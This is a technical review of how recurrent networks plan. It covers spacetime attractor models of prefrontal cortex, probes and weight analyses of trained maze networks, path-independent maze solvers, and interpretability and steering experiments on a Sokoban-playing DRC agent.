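Here $R_{\delta i}$ is the reward at square $i$ in δ moves, and β, usually 9, sets the weight of rewards. The first sum is the activity of the squares the agent could have come from, and the second is the activity of the squares it could go to next. The network then subtracts the same number from all potentials with the same delay, so that their rates, $r = e^z$, add up to 1. τ is 50, so each iteration moves a potential one fiftieth of the way toward its target.

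At a fixed point the rates satisfy

$$r^*_{\delta i} \propto e^{\beta R_{\delta i}}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,r^*_{\delta-1,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\,r^*_{\delta+1,k}\Big)$$

Because the factors multiply, a square stays active only if the agent can reach it from one active square and leave it for another. The agent moves to the neighbouring square that is most active at δ = 1. The activity then shifts by one delay, and the rest of the plan stays intact.

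### Settling on one of two routes

To follow the equation through a small case, take a three-by-three grid with a wall in the centre:

```
S 1 2
4 # 3
5 6 G
```

The agent starts at S, must move at every step, and earns a reward only if it is at G after exactly four moves. It can go through squares 1, 2 and 3 or through squares 4, 5 and 6. Activity is spread out at first, but units for impossible combinations of square and delay soon become inactive. For example, the unit for square 3 at delay 1 (after one move) has no active neighbour at delay 0. This leaves two active units at each of delays 1, 2 and 3, one for each route.

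Suppose noise gives the upper route 55 per cent of the activity at each of these delays. To shorten the arithmetic, set τ to 1, so that every update jumps straight to its target. At delay 2, square 2 has support from square 1 before it and square 3 after it, which gives 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. Square 5 gets 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. After normalisation, square 2 has 60 per cent. At delays 1 and 3 the two routes differ only in the support they get from delay 2, so those units take over its 60 per cent in the next update. Every two updates therefore square the odds in favour of the upper route:

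| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the upper route | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |

An even split is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because any small lead grows. In simulations by Jensen's team, a network with separate routes to the goal settled on different routes on different trials, without a strong bias toward any of them.

The stable state can represent two routes at once. On a two-by-two grid, for example, two routes lead from start to goal, each through one intermediate square. Both squares receive the same support, so they settle at 50 per cent each, even if one started higher. Noise then determines the move.

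The equation approximates planning as inference, which calculates how likely the agent is to be at each location at each time, assuming that it will do well. An exact calculation would leave the two routes in the example at 50 per cent each and would need three groups of units for every delay. The spacetime attractor needs only one group per delay because it treats the delays as independent, and this simplification drives it toward a single route.

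Other recurrent models produce routes differently. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a model in which activity spreads through a population of columns and yields a trajectory. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) presents an agent that samples imagined action sequences from its own policy and learns when doing so is worth the time. Each sequence is a separate event that a researcher could count. In a spacetime attractor, the candidates overlap and share units, so evidence that the network compares them has to come from how one gains at the expense of the others.

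### What the stable state depends on

If one route to the goal is shorter, the hand-built network reliably settles on it, because the shorter route has the larger basin of attraction. But if the network starts close to the state for the longer route, it stays there, so reaching a stable state does not guarantee that the network has found the best plan.

The network can even settle on an impossible plan, such as a jump straight from the start to the goal. According to the supplement to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, this happens when the reward inputs overpower the links between units, or when noise adds weak links between distant squares. The team could avoid such jumps by supplying reward inputs only for times at which the agent could already have reached the goal. In ten-by-ten mazes without noise, the network then reliably planned routes of 15 moves and sometimes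 found routes of 30.

These longer tests address part of a reviewer's complaint that the plans in the examples were very short, but only for the hand-built network. The trained networks never planned more than six moves on 16 squares.

In the public reviews of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, the same reviewer asked whether a represented path would last without sustained input. The path in the hand-built network does not last, unlike the bits in a flip-flop network. When the team set the reward input to 0 after the network had settled, its activity spread out again around the agent's position. The team added this test to the revised version and acknowledged there that the fixed points depend on continuing inputs. In this respect the network resembles the earlier one-unit example, whose attractors appear and disappear as its input changes.

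### Networks trained to choose the next move

The hand-built network shows that settling can produce a plan, but its designers chose every unit and connection. To test whether training produces the same solution, Jensen's team trained five networks of 800 ReLU units, each in a different four-by-four maze.

In the main task, the reward landscape, each square has a random reward between −1 and +1 at each time step, and the agent has six moves to collect as much reward as it can. It may have to pass up a good reward now to be in the right place later. The network receives the values of all the rewards as input during a planning phase of five to seven steps, in which the agent can't move. These inputs then go to zero, and the network must choose its moves from memory.

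Supervised training taught the network to choose the moves an optimal agent would choose, and penalised large weights and high activity. Nothing in the training required the network to predict where the agent would be several moves later. However, the network learned from a perfect planner's choices rather than through model-free reinforcement learning. The team expect reinforcement learning to give similar results but have not tested this.

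The reward landscape supplies less of the plan than one reviewer suggested. The reviewer objected that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan as a sequence, which the network would only have to process. But suppose one corner offers 0.9 after two moves and the opposite corner offers 0.9 after three. No agent can collect both, and the list of rewards alone does not show this, so the network has to combine the rewards with the layout of the maze. The trained networks' choices also followed the total reward that a move made possible more closely than its immediate reward.

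The objection is stronger outside this task. Here the rewards and walls do not depend on what the agent does, whereas in Sokoban every push changes which pushes are possible later. Jensen's team say they study planning with a known reward function and leave open how the brain would compute one. They propose, but do not demonstrate, that in problems such as fetching a key to open a door, the unit for being at the key could enable the later move through the door.

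### Reading the future from the hidden state

The team tested whether the trained networks represented whole routes by training linear probes to predict the agent's location at each later time. A probe could do fairly well from the current location alone, because the agent can't get far in a few moves. They therefore trained each probe on trials from 15 of the 16 possible current locations and tested it on the one left out. The probes still predicted future locations, both at the end of the planning phase and while the agent was moving.

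The plan also shifted forward over time, as it does in the hand-built network. A probe trained to predict the location at time 3 from the activity at time 1 could also predict the location two moves ahead at other times. The trained networks did this while their reward inputs were zero, so they could maintain a route without the signal that had selected it. When the agent began to move, the route information moved from one set of directions in the hidden state to another, which suggests that the networks separate working out a route from following it.

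Probes alone do not show that a network can use what it represents. Nakamura and Katori (2026), in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model*, studied a network that must remember a goal on a five-by-five grid through a delay and then choose several moves toward it. One version had connections whose strength changes briefly with recent activity, and the other had only fixed connections. During the delay, a linear readout could identify the goal very accurately even in the fixed version. With added noise, however, the fixed version's success rate fell from 75.8 to 49.5 per cent, while the other version's fell only from 91.8 to 89.2 per cent.

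### Simpler goals leave no timetable

Whether the networks explicitly represented the future depended on the task. Jensen's team also trained networks to reach a goal that stayed in one place during a trial, or to intercept one that moved. These networks did not reliably learn to represent where the agent would be at each future time.

The supplementary tests combined a still or moving goal with rewards that were visible throughout or only during the planning phase. Only the network that had to catch a moving goal from memory had a representation that carried over to new current locations. A network trained on moving goals failed badly in the reward landscape. The other networks represented whether the agent would visit a particular square at some point, which is enough to head for a goal and needs less activity and smaller weights than representing when the agent will visit each square.

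Training a network on trials of a fixed length is not enough to produce such codes, a possibility also raised in review. The goal tasks also lasted at most six moves, yet three of the four networks did not learn the code. The task probably has to make the timing of each visit matter, as the reward landscape does. Networks with fewer than about 300 units also did not learn the code, and they did worse at the task.

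The simpler tasks suggest that other agents may reach their goals every time without having a step-by-step route for a probe to find. Finding no route would not show that an agent ignores the future, because the agent may represent the future in a coarser form.

### The maze in the weights

A network could represent future locations without computing them the way a spacetime attractor does. The weights give better evidence on this point, although no single unit in a trained network stands for one square at one time. The team first used six million simulated trials to find a direction in the hidden state for each location at each delay, keeping the directions as close to perpendicular as they could. If $C$ is the matrix of these directions and $W$ the matrix of recurrent weights, then

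$$W_{\text{eff}} = C\,W\,C^\top$$

gives the strength of the link from each place and time to every other.

The links between successive delays closely matched the maze in which the network had trained. Their correlation with its adjacency matrix averaged 0.91, compared with 0.72 for control mazes. The control value is high because mazes on the same grid lack many of the same connections. Of the 256 ordered pairs of squares in a four-by-four grid, at least 192 consist of squares that are neither identical nor neighbours, so no maze can connect them in one move. The difference between 0.91 and 0.72 therefore matters more than the 0.91 itself. The team left out the links between the present and the next move because training on legal moves could have shaped those directly.

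As the theory predicts, the agent's position also fed into the directions for the present, and each reward fed into those for its own time. Weaker links, absent from the hand-built network, connected more distant delays and matched the squares an agent could reach in two or more moves. Together, the links amount to a transition model that the network stores in its weights and uses to work out the route.

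A maze stored in the weights would be of little use if a passage were blocked. The team therefore trained more networks in mazes whose walls changed on every trial, with the wall positions as an input. With fixed weights, these networks did nearly as well as those trained in a single maze. They represented future moves from one square to the next rather than future squares. The input for each wall suppressed moves through it, so the remaining links matched the current maze. A memorized list of moves or a table of stored responses lacks this flexibility.

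### Pushing a network toward another route

If a trained network has settled into an attractor, it should recover from a small disturbance. To test this, the team chose rewards that created two good routes. Every square on the better route had a reward of 1.0, three squares on the other had 0.7, and all remaining squares had −1. After the planning phase, the team pushed the hidden state in the direction that represents being on one square of the worse route two moves ahead.

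A weak push had little effect, but a strong one switched the represented path to the whole of the worse route, including squares at times that received no push. This is good evidence that the links between times keep the route consistent. If each step of the plan were stored independently, pushing one step would not have changed the others.

After the push ended, the theory's hand-built network stayed on the worse route, which was a second stable state for the same inputs. The trained networks returned to the better route. The team conclude that without the push the trained networks have only one stable fixed point, which may protect them from getting stuck on a poor plan. The test supports this for the second-best route, but only a search from many starting states could rule out other fixed points.

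The first preprint of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* notes that the hand-built network needed stronger pushes because its attractors are deeper. The strengths tried on it went up to 500, compared with 10 on the trained networks.

One reviewer doubted that the trained networks were attractor networks, because they ran for few steps relative to the slow response of their units. The *eLife* editors also considered the question open when they assessed the first version. Each stage of the push test lasted ten environment steps, with ten network iterations per step. The units had a time constant of five iterations, so each stage lasted 20 time constants, long enough for leftover activity in a single unit to fade almost completely. Slow units alone therefore can't explain why the better route came back.

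But a network whose final state depends only on its input, like the input-driven cycle in the previous section, also returns after a disturbance. The recovery is informative here because the weights also contain a transition model and a push changes the whole route. The trained networks are attractor networks in the sense that their states return after a disturbance, but the test gives no evidence that they hold several competing plans as stable alternatives.

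### Solving a maze without moving

Some recurrent networks take in an image of a maze and return an image of the solution, without taking any actions. A common version of the task comes from *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021). The maze has white corridors, black walls, a green start and a red end. The network must output 1 for every pixel on the best path and 0 for all others, and a single wrong pixel counts as failure. The dataset has 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes, from 9×9 to 13×13.

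Because such a network applies the same layers repeatedly, it can run for more iterations than it did in training when given a larger maze. The extra iterations help only if they don't spoil an answer that was already correct, a problem known as overthinking. The networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) avoid it by converging to fixed points, where further iterations leave the answer unchanged, so they need no rule for when to stop. On the largest mazes they used more than 2,000 iterations, the equivalent of over 10,000 convolutional layers.

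These networks are trained to output a route, so we should expect to find the route in their activity. How they reach it, and whether they reach it from any starting state, is more informative. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studies equilibrium models, which compute an answer by letting their hidden state settle. It defines a network as path independent if, given enough iterations, the network reaches the same steady behaviour from any initial hidden state.

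Networks that were more path independent did better on problems harder than those they had trained on. Path independence on a particular hard problem was also a good sign that the network's answer was right. When Anil and colleagues changed the training to encourage path independence, performance on harder problems improved, and when they penalised it, performance got worse, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence.

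If a maze has one correct solution, a network that finds it from every starting state must always give the same output, so it is path independent. But a path-independent network can still be wrong. For example, the update $h' = 0.5h$ converges to 0 from every start, whatever the problem. Jensen's hand-built network is not path independent. This does no harm when two routes are equally good, but it can leave the network on the longer route when one is shorter. His trained networks come closer to path independence, because they returned to the better route after a push.

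A network's output can settle even if its hidden state never reaches a fixed point. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) reports that the hidden states of maze-solving networks sometimes form a limit cycle even though the solution is correct. The hidden state has many more dimensions than the output, so different hidden states can produce the same output. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the output depends only on $a$. If $a$ settles at 1 while $b$ keeps switching between 1 and −1, the output stays constant while the hidden state alternates between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, −1)$. Measuring only how much the output changes from one iteration to the next, as *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* does in one of its tests, would miss such a cycle.

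The 2024 study detects cycles from the shape formed by a network's late hidden states, using two counts from topology, $B_0$ for the number of separate pieces and $B_1$ for the number of loops. If the network has converged or nearly converged to a fixed point, the states form one piece with no loop, while states spread around a ring form at least one loop. Across many mazes, the study found three kinds of long-run behaviour.

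Both counts are necessary. The one-unit network that alternates between 0.957 and −0.957 gives two pieces and no loop, although it repeats forever.

Convergence doesn't show which algorithm a maze network uses. A network could start with every open square marked and, in each round, unmark any square other than the start and end that has at most one marked neighbour. In a maze without loops, this removes the dead ends until only the correct path is left, and then nothing changes. The procedure takes more rounds when the dead ends are longer, but it never scores or compares routes.

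Scrambling the hidden state can help distinguish such procedures. If one square in the middle of the path is unmarked, dead-end filling never restores it, and the rest of the path disappears square by square. The maze of numbers described earlier, in which each square computes its distance to the exit, recovers from any set of wrong numbers. A path-independent network therefore can't be using dead-end filling in this simple form. A maze with two open routes of different lengths is another test because dead-end filling leaves both marked, while the distances lead along the shorter one.

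## A Sokoban agent that does better with time to think

Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an agent that plays Sokoban one move at a time, unlike the maze solvers in the previous section, which output a route but never act on it. The DRC learned to play from reward alone, without an optimal planner to copy. When run for extra iterations, it solves levels that it otherwise fails.

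### Nine layers for every move

The network keeps the layout of the board almost to the end. First, an encoder with two convolutional layers turns the image into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. A convolution computes a square's new numbers from the current numbers of that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

Three ConvLSTM layers then update the memory. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that keeps a separate memory for each square and connects neighbouring squares by convolutions. Each layer has a cell state $c$ and an output $h$:

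$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot u, \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two grids number by number. The new content is $u$, while $f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i$ how much new content to add, and $o$ how much of the result to pass on. The layer computes all four from the encoded image, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The first layer has no layer below it, so it uses the last layer's output from the previous pass instead.

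One pass through the recurrent layers is a tick. DRC(3,3) has three layers and makes three ticks per environment step:

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)$$

The hidden state $s$ contains every layer's $c$ and $h$, $e_t$ is the encoded image, and $F$ is one tick. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, using the same weights each time, so it applies nine layers in sequence. Each layer also receives a summary of its previous output, based on the average and maximum over the whole board, so some information can cross it in one tick.

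A final layer of 256 units combines information from all the squares and feeds the two actor-critic outputs, which are the action probabilities and the forecast of future reward.

The replication by Taufeeque and colleagues has 1,285,125 weights, nearly two thirds of them in the final layer. Each recurrent layer has only about 149,000. Guez and colleagues listed about 2.04 million for their version. Taufeeque and colleagues asked them about the difference and learned that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were typos.

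### Three signs of planning

Of the three behavioural signs of planning that Guez and colleagues looked for, the first was generalisation to new levels.

They compared DRC(3,3) with other networks on unseen levels from the unfiltered set, the easiest of their three. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

| Network | Design | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
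|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory for each square | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Deep, no memory | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | Convolutional, no memory | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Built-in tree of possible actions | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Built-in calculation of values | 12 | 56 |

The three networks with built-in planning components did worse than the two without any memory, although I2A had scored 90 per cent in its original study under somewhat different training conditions. The DRC's score is weak evidence of planning, because the ResNet solved almost as many levels without carrying information from one step to the next. The DRC also learned faster, which is more striking than its score.

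When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. The larger network also generalised better when both learned by copying an expert's moves, so its advantage may come from a design that suits the game rather than from planning.

The agents were also tested on levels with more boxes than the four they had trained on. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5. An earlier study of I2A reported a drop of 34 points.

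For the third sign, the team made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The image stayed the same while the hidden state kept changing. The DRC agents then solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without a grid did not improve.

To build the medium set, the team generated new levels and kept those that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row with its memory reset at every step. The set therefore favours levels on which memory and extra computation are likely to help. On the unfiltered levels, the DRC had little room to improve.

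### Six extra steps

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for about two billion steps and tested it with different numbers of thinking steps. During a thinking step, the agent sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not executed. Six thinking steps, or 18 extra ticks, raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. With more steps, up to 16, the gain was slightly smaller.

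Published accounts of this effect don't always agree. A later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues gives a gain of 4.7 per cent from showing the first observation ten times, and appears to credit it to Guez and colleagues. That figure comes from the six-step test in the replication, whereas Guez and colleagues reported about 5 per cent from up to ten steps. Bush and colleagues found that their separately trained agent also solved more medium and hard levels with up to five thinking steps.

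Six thinking steps improved the replicated agent's performance overall but made it worse on some levels. Of all levels, 6.87 per cent went from unsolved to solved, and 2.23 per cent went from solved to unsolved. The agent solved another 19 per cent both with and without the thinking steps but earned a higher total reward with them. On a further 5 per cent that it solved both ways, its total reward was lower with them.

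Without thinking time, the agent failed one level because it first pushed one box a square to the right, and its attempt to deliver a second box then blocked a third from its target. With six thinking steps, it solved the level by delivering the second box first, which left room for the others. But thinking could also make a solution worse. In another level, the agent found a shorter solution without the extra steps. With them, it placed a box early and then had to go back for the rest.

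Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit kept growing on the hard levels but shrank on the medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels. A simpler possible reason is that the agent had fewer failures left to fix. Between 100 million and two billion training steps, the share of medium levels it failed without thinking time fell from 52 to 23 per cent. If thinking time had always turned the same fraction of failures into successes, its benefit would have more than halved.

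### Greedy by default

Extra thinking time helped most on levels where placing boxes early led to failure. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. Without thinking time, it put its first box on a target about four steps earlier on average and also placed the second and third boxes sooner, but then could not finish the level.

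The reward scheme used in training encourages this haste. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and future rewards are discounted by 3 per cent per step. A delay of six steps therefore reduces the weight of every later reward to $0.97^6$, or about 83 per cent. To make up for the discount on the bonus for finishing, the delay must raise the chance of success by about a fifth, for example from 50 to 60 per cent. On most levels it's better to start at once.

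Levels whose shortest solution was longer tended to need more thinking steps. But the number of steps needed was at most weakly correlated with the level's difficulty for A\*, a standard search algorithm, measured by how many positions A\* had to examine. If the DRC searches, it probably does so in a different order from A\* or with different shortcuts.

A conventional search program also tends to keep improving when it has more time, whereas the replicated DRC's gain had levelled off after six steps. Guez and colleagues used a DRC(1,1) to guide one such program, which solved 94 per cent of the hard levels in ten hours. A DRC(9,1) playing normally solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

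### Walking in circles

Without forced thinking steps, the agent sometimes walks in a cycle back to its starting square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that the agent has learned to do it to gain computation time before a move it can't undo. In one level, the agent went back and forth several times before its first push, but when given six thinking steps first, it went straight to the box.

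They recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, counting overlapping cycles as one. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when the agent has had the least time to compute and a mistake can do the most harm. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the cycles in those first five steps.

In a second test, whenever the agent was about to walk a cycle of $N$ steps, the researchers made it stand still for $N$ steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of cases, it then made the same moves as it had after the real cycle, for 30 steps or more. This suggests that the cycles affect later play through the time they take rather than through the walking itself.

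They also checked whether the agent had only postponed the cycle. In 82.4 per cent of runs, the agent made no cycle during the $N$ steps after standing still. This is below the 98.8 per cent after a real cycle, but without the pause all these runs would have begun a cycle at that point.

The tests support the claim that extra computation makes pacing unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence that the agent paces in order to compute. It might also turn back because its first choice was unstable. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths to a single box, the agent took three steps along the right-hand path, then turned around and followed the left-hand one. An agent that starts walking before its choice has settled would also produce most of its cycles early, and fewer after thinking steps.

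Taufeeque and colleagues reply that training should have removed the cycles if they were useless, since it was long enough to eliminate them in their ResNet, which almost never walks in cycles. But the ResNet has no memory, so it would repeat the same cycle forever, while the DRC loses only a few tenths of a point and some time on a cycle. Training therefore puts much less pressure on the DRC to stop cycling.

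They also trained a probe to detect from the hidden state whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. The network therefore has no clear signal that the agent is in a cycle, although it could have learned a useful habit of cycling without one.

Adding a "do nothing" action with a smaller penalty than a move would help to separate the two explanations for the pacing. The replicated network can choose only among four moves, so it has to walk or bump into a wall to pass the time. Retraining it with the new action should teach it to stand still if it paces to gain time, but the action alone would not steady its choice if it paces because that choice is unstable.

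### What the extra ticks might do

The gain from thinking steps might not involve planning. Each recurrent layer connects a square only to its immediate neighbours, so the extra ticks might just let information spread across the board.

The simplest form of this explanation fails because information about every square can influence the first move without any thinking steps. Information has to travel only seven squares to cross the eight-by-eight board, and the nine layers carry it nine squares in one step. The board-wide summaries spread it even faster.

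Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks, so information travels as far per step as in DRC(3,3). Five thinking steps increased the share of medium levels it solved by only 0.8 per cent. This suggests that how far information travels is not the main limit, although the agent was also weaker and had trained for only 100 million steps. The LSTM without a grid is a less useful control. Every part of its memory receives information from the whole board at once, so an explanation based on spreading information also predicts no gain from thinking steps.

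Information might have to travel along corridors rather than straight across the board. A box's route can be much longer than seven squares, and the later work by Taufeeque and colleagues indicates that the network extends a path by only a few squares per tick. But if the network is spreading a route that bends around walls and stops at obstacles, then this spreading is part of working out the solution rather than an alternative to it.

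Another possible explanation is that the memory needs a few steps to settle at the start of any level. The levelling off after six steps fits this idea, but the link between thinking time and solution length does not. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on larger boards, after replacing its final layer with a simple readout that works on boards of any size. It needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level, far longer than a general warm-up should take. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more, so its hidden state had not settled on a lasting solution by step 16.

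Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't exclude the remaining alternative, a rule of thumb that takes many passes to apply. For example, a network could first mark the target squares as safe. In each pass it would also mark every square from which one push can move a box onto a safe square, as long as the agent has room behind the box. In the one-box level with a target on the right, the first pass marks the square next to the target and the second marks the box's square. No pass marks the top row, so an agent that only pushes boxes onto safe squares would avoid the fatal first move.

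An agent with this rule would handle new layouts and extra boxes, and it would benefit from thinking steps because longer corridors take more passes. It might turn around when a new mark changed its choice of box. But its memory would contain only a map of safe squares, with no sequence of future moves. Researchers have to examine what the DRC's grid of activations represents during the extra ticks to tell this agent apart from one that works out routes.

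## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC's memory contains a route or only a map of safe squares by searching it for two features that together would show what the agent will do on each square.

### Arrows on the board

One feature is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. The other is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. Each has five possible values: the four directions and "never".

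In the one-box level whose solution is left, up, right, right, the box feature is "right" on the box's square and on the square next to it, and "never" everywhere else. The agent feature marks the four squares that the agent will enter, which are "left", "up", "right" and "right" when labelled by the direction of each move. The two features show the whole solution when drawn as arrows. After the first push, the box's old square changes to "never" because no box will leave it again.

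With four boxes, the arrows are no longer a complete plan. They show where each box will go but not which goes first. If two boxes will cross the same square, the arrow there shows only the earlier crossing. The arrows thus represent the plan by location, whereas Jensen's spacetime attractor represents the agent's position at each future time.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the DRC represents which action it will take at each future step. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes given just the board.

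A researcher who had tried only that feature might have concluded that the agent has no plan. Something similar seems to have happened when Du and Chung gave the same task to rival AI research systems for comparison. The systems recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of the findings, apparently because they chose early on to probe unsuitable features.

### What the probes recover

Roughly nine squares in ten have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five values and averaged the scores. On levels the agent had not trained on, single-square probes of the second layer scored about 93 out of 100 for the box arrows and 86 for the agent arrows. Probes given only the square's contents scored about 25 and 23.

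That baseline is easy to beat, because one empty square doesn't show whether a box will cross it. When the probes could read a three-by-three patch, the baseline rose to about 52 and 46, while the scores from the agent's memory rose only to 95 and 89. The activations for one square therefore contain most of what the probe needs. However, even the larger baseline uses only a patch of the board, while the agent's activations draw on all of it. Probing an untrained DRC would be a stricter test of what training adds.

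### Routes that change before the first move

If the agent works out its route over time, the arrows should become more accurate. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the arrows after each tick. The scores rose for both features in all three layers. These scores compare the arrows with what the agent later did, so they measure how close it was to settling on its eventual route, and they would be high even if that route included a push that made the level unsolvable.

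In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind the box or to reach another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows led the other box to a different target.

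Bush and colleagues also altered boards during play. When they put a wall across the planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five examples they published. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. The arrows connected boxes to targets even on boards without the agent, though in some cases they later vanished.

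These levels were handmade as clear examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does so. They also don't show why a bad route disappears. The agent may predict that the route will fail, or a local rule may erase arrows that run into a wall.

A set of corridor levels gives better evidence that distant consequences affect the first move. Each has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target in the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point at once but shuts the agent out of the corridor. Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and recorded how much thinking time the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

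| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The agent needed about one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four extra squares of corridor. In examples from the longest corridors, the arrows for the agent's path grew backward from the far box, and the planned first push changed once the arrows reached the entrance. The network's layers can carry raw information nine squares in three ticks, so the delay probably comes from building the path. A map of safe squares might spread at a similar pace, but it would not contain a path for the probe to read.

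### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to a solution. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They made two kinds of level, 25 of each, then flipped and rotated them to get 200 of each. In the first kind, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the second, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route.

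At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

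| Layer changed | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. Their results also varied widely; for the agent's route, the standard deviation across five sets was more than 30 percentage points. The evidence for the box arrows is therefore much stronger in the third layer than in the first.

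The two kinds of arrow also seem to work differently. When the researchers used the direction vectors without the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They infer that the agent's route depends more than the box's on squares the agent has marked to avoid.

Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better, because making it choose a worse route might only show that the intervention disrupts it. They used 200 levels that were similar to the corridor levels and that the agent did not solve without thinking time. In one version of the test, they added a single arrow showing the agent stepping onto the target in the corridor entrance. This was highly successful in the second layer. The agent pushed the near box out of the way, although the arrow did not specify that push. Changing a later part of the plan therefore changed an earlier move,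 which would not happen if the plan were a list of independently stored moves.

A vector meant to make the agent push the near box aside worked no better than a random vector in the second layer, but it worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in or just after the second layer and revises the box routes in the third.

### Single arrows on hard levels

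Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar arrows in their own DRC(3,3), but on the hard levels of the standard collection. Their probes read 192 numbers per square, taken from all three layers. The box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure appears to cover only moves that took place, so arrows for moves that never happened would not lower it. Such arrows do lower the F1 score, which was 86 for this probe.

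Their interventions also used a different formula. If $p$ is the probe's vector for the desired direction and $h$ the activations, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score, $p^\top h$, to a chosen value $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 30$, it adds 26 to a score of 4 and 40 to a score of −10. Adding the plain vector, as Bush and colleagues did, raises both scores by the same amount, which may be too little for the lower one. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions and for "no visit" to zero.

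They changed the arrow on one square at thousands of moments in the game and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The action matched in 49.3 per cent of cases for box arrows and 7.1 per cent for agent arrows. When they tried all three alternative directions at each moment and counted a success if any worked, the rates were 82.5 per cent for box arrows and 20.7 per cent for agent arrows.

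These rates are not directly comparable with the much better ones from the handmade levels, where the long routes that Bush and colleagues imposed always led to a solution. On a hard level, an arbitrary change of direction may make the level unsolvable, and the box interventions seemed to fail when the new push would have caused an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if it later had to get the box away from that wall. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure to allow for this.

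An agent that plans should resist such a push, so some of the failures could be evidence of planning. But the network may instead have malfunctioned because the change contradicted the rest of the route it represented. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square and left the others representing the old route, whereas Bush and colleagues kept suppressing the entire short route.

The measures of success also differ. Bush and colleagues required the agent to complete a level by a particular route, while Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a change in a single action. One network had also trained for eight times as long as the other. The best box results, 80.6 and 82.5 per cent, are close only by coincidence.

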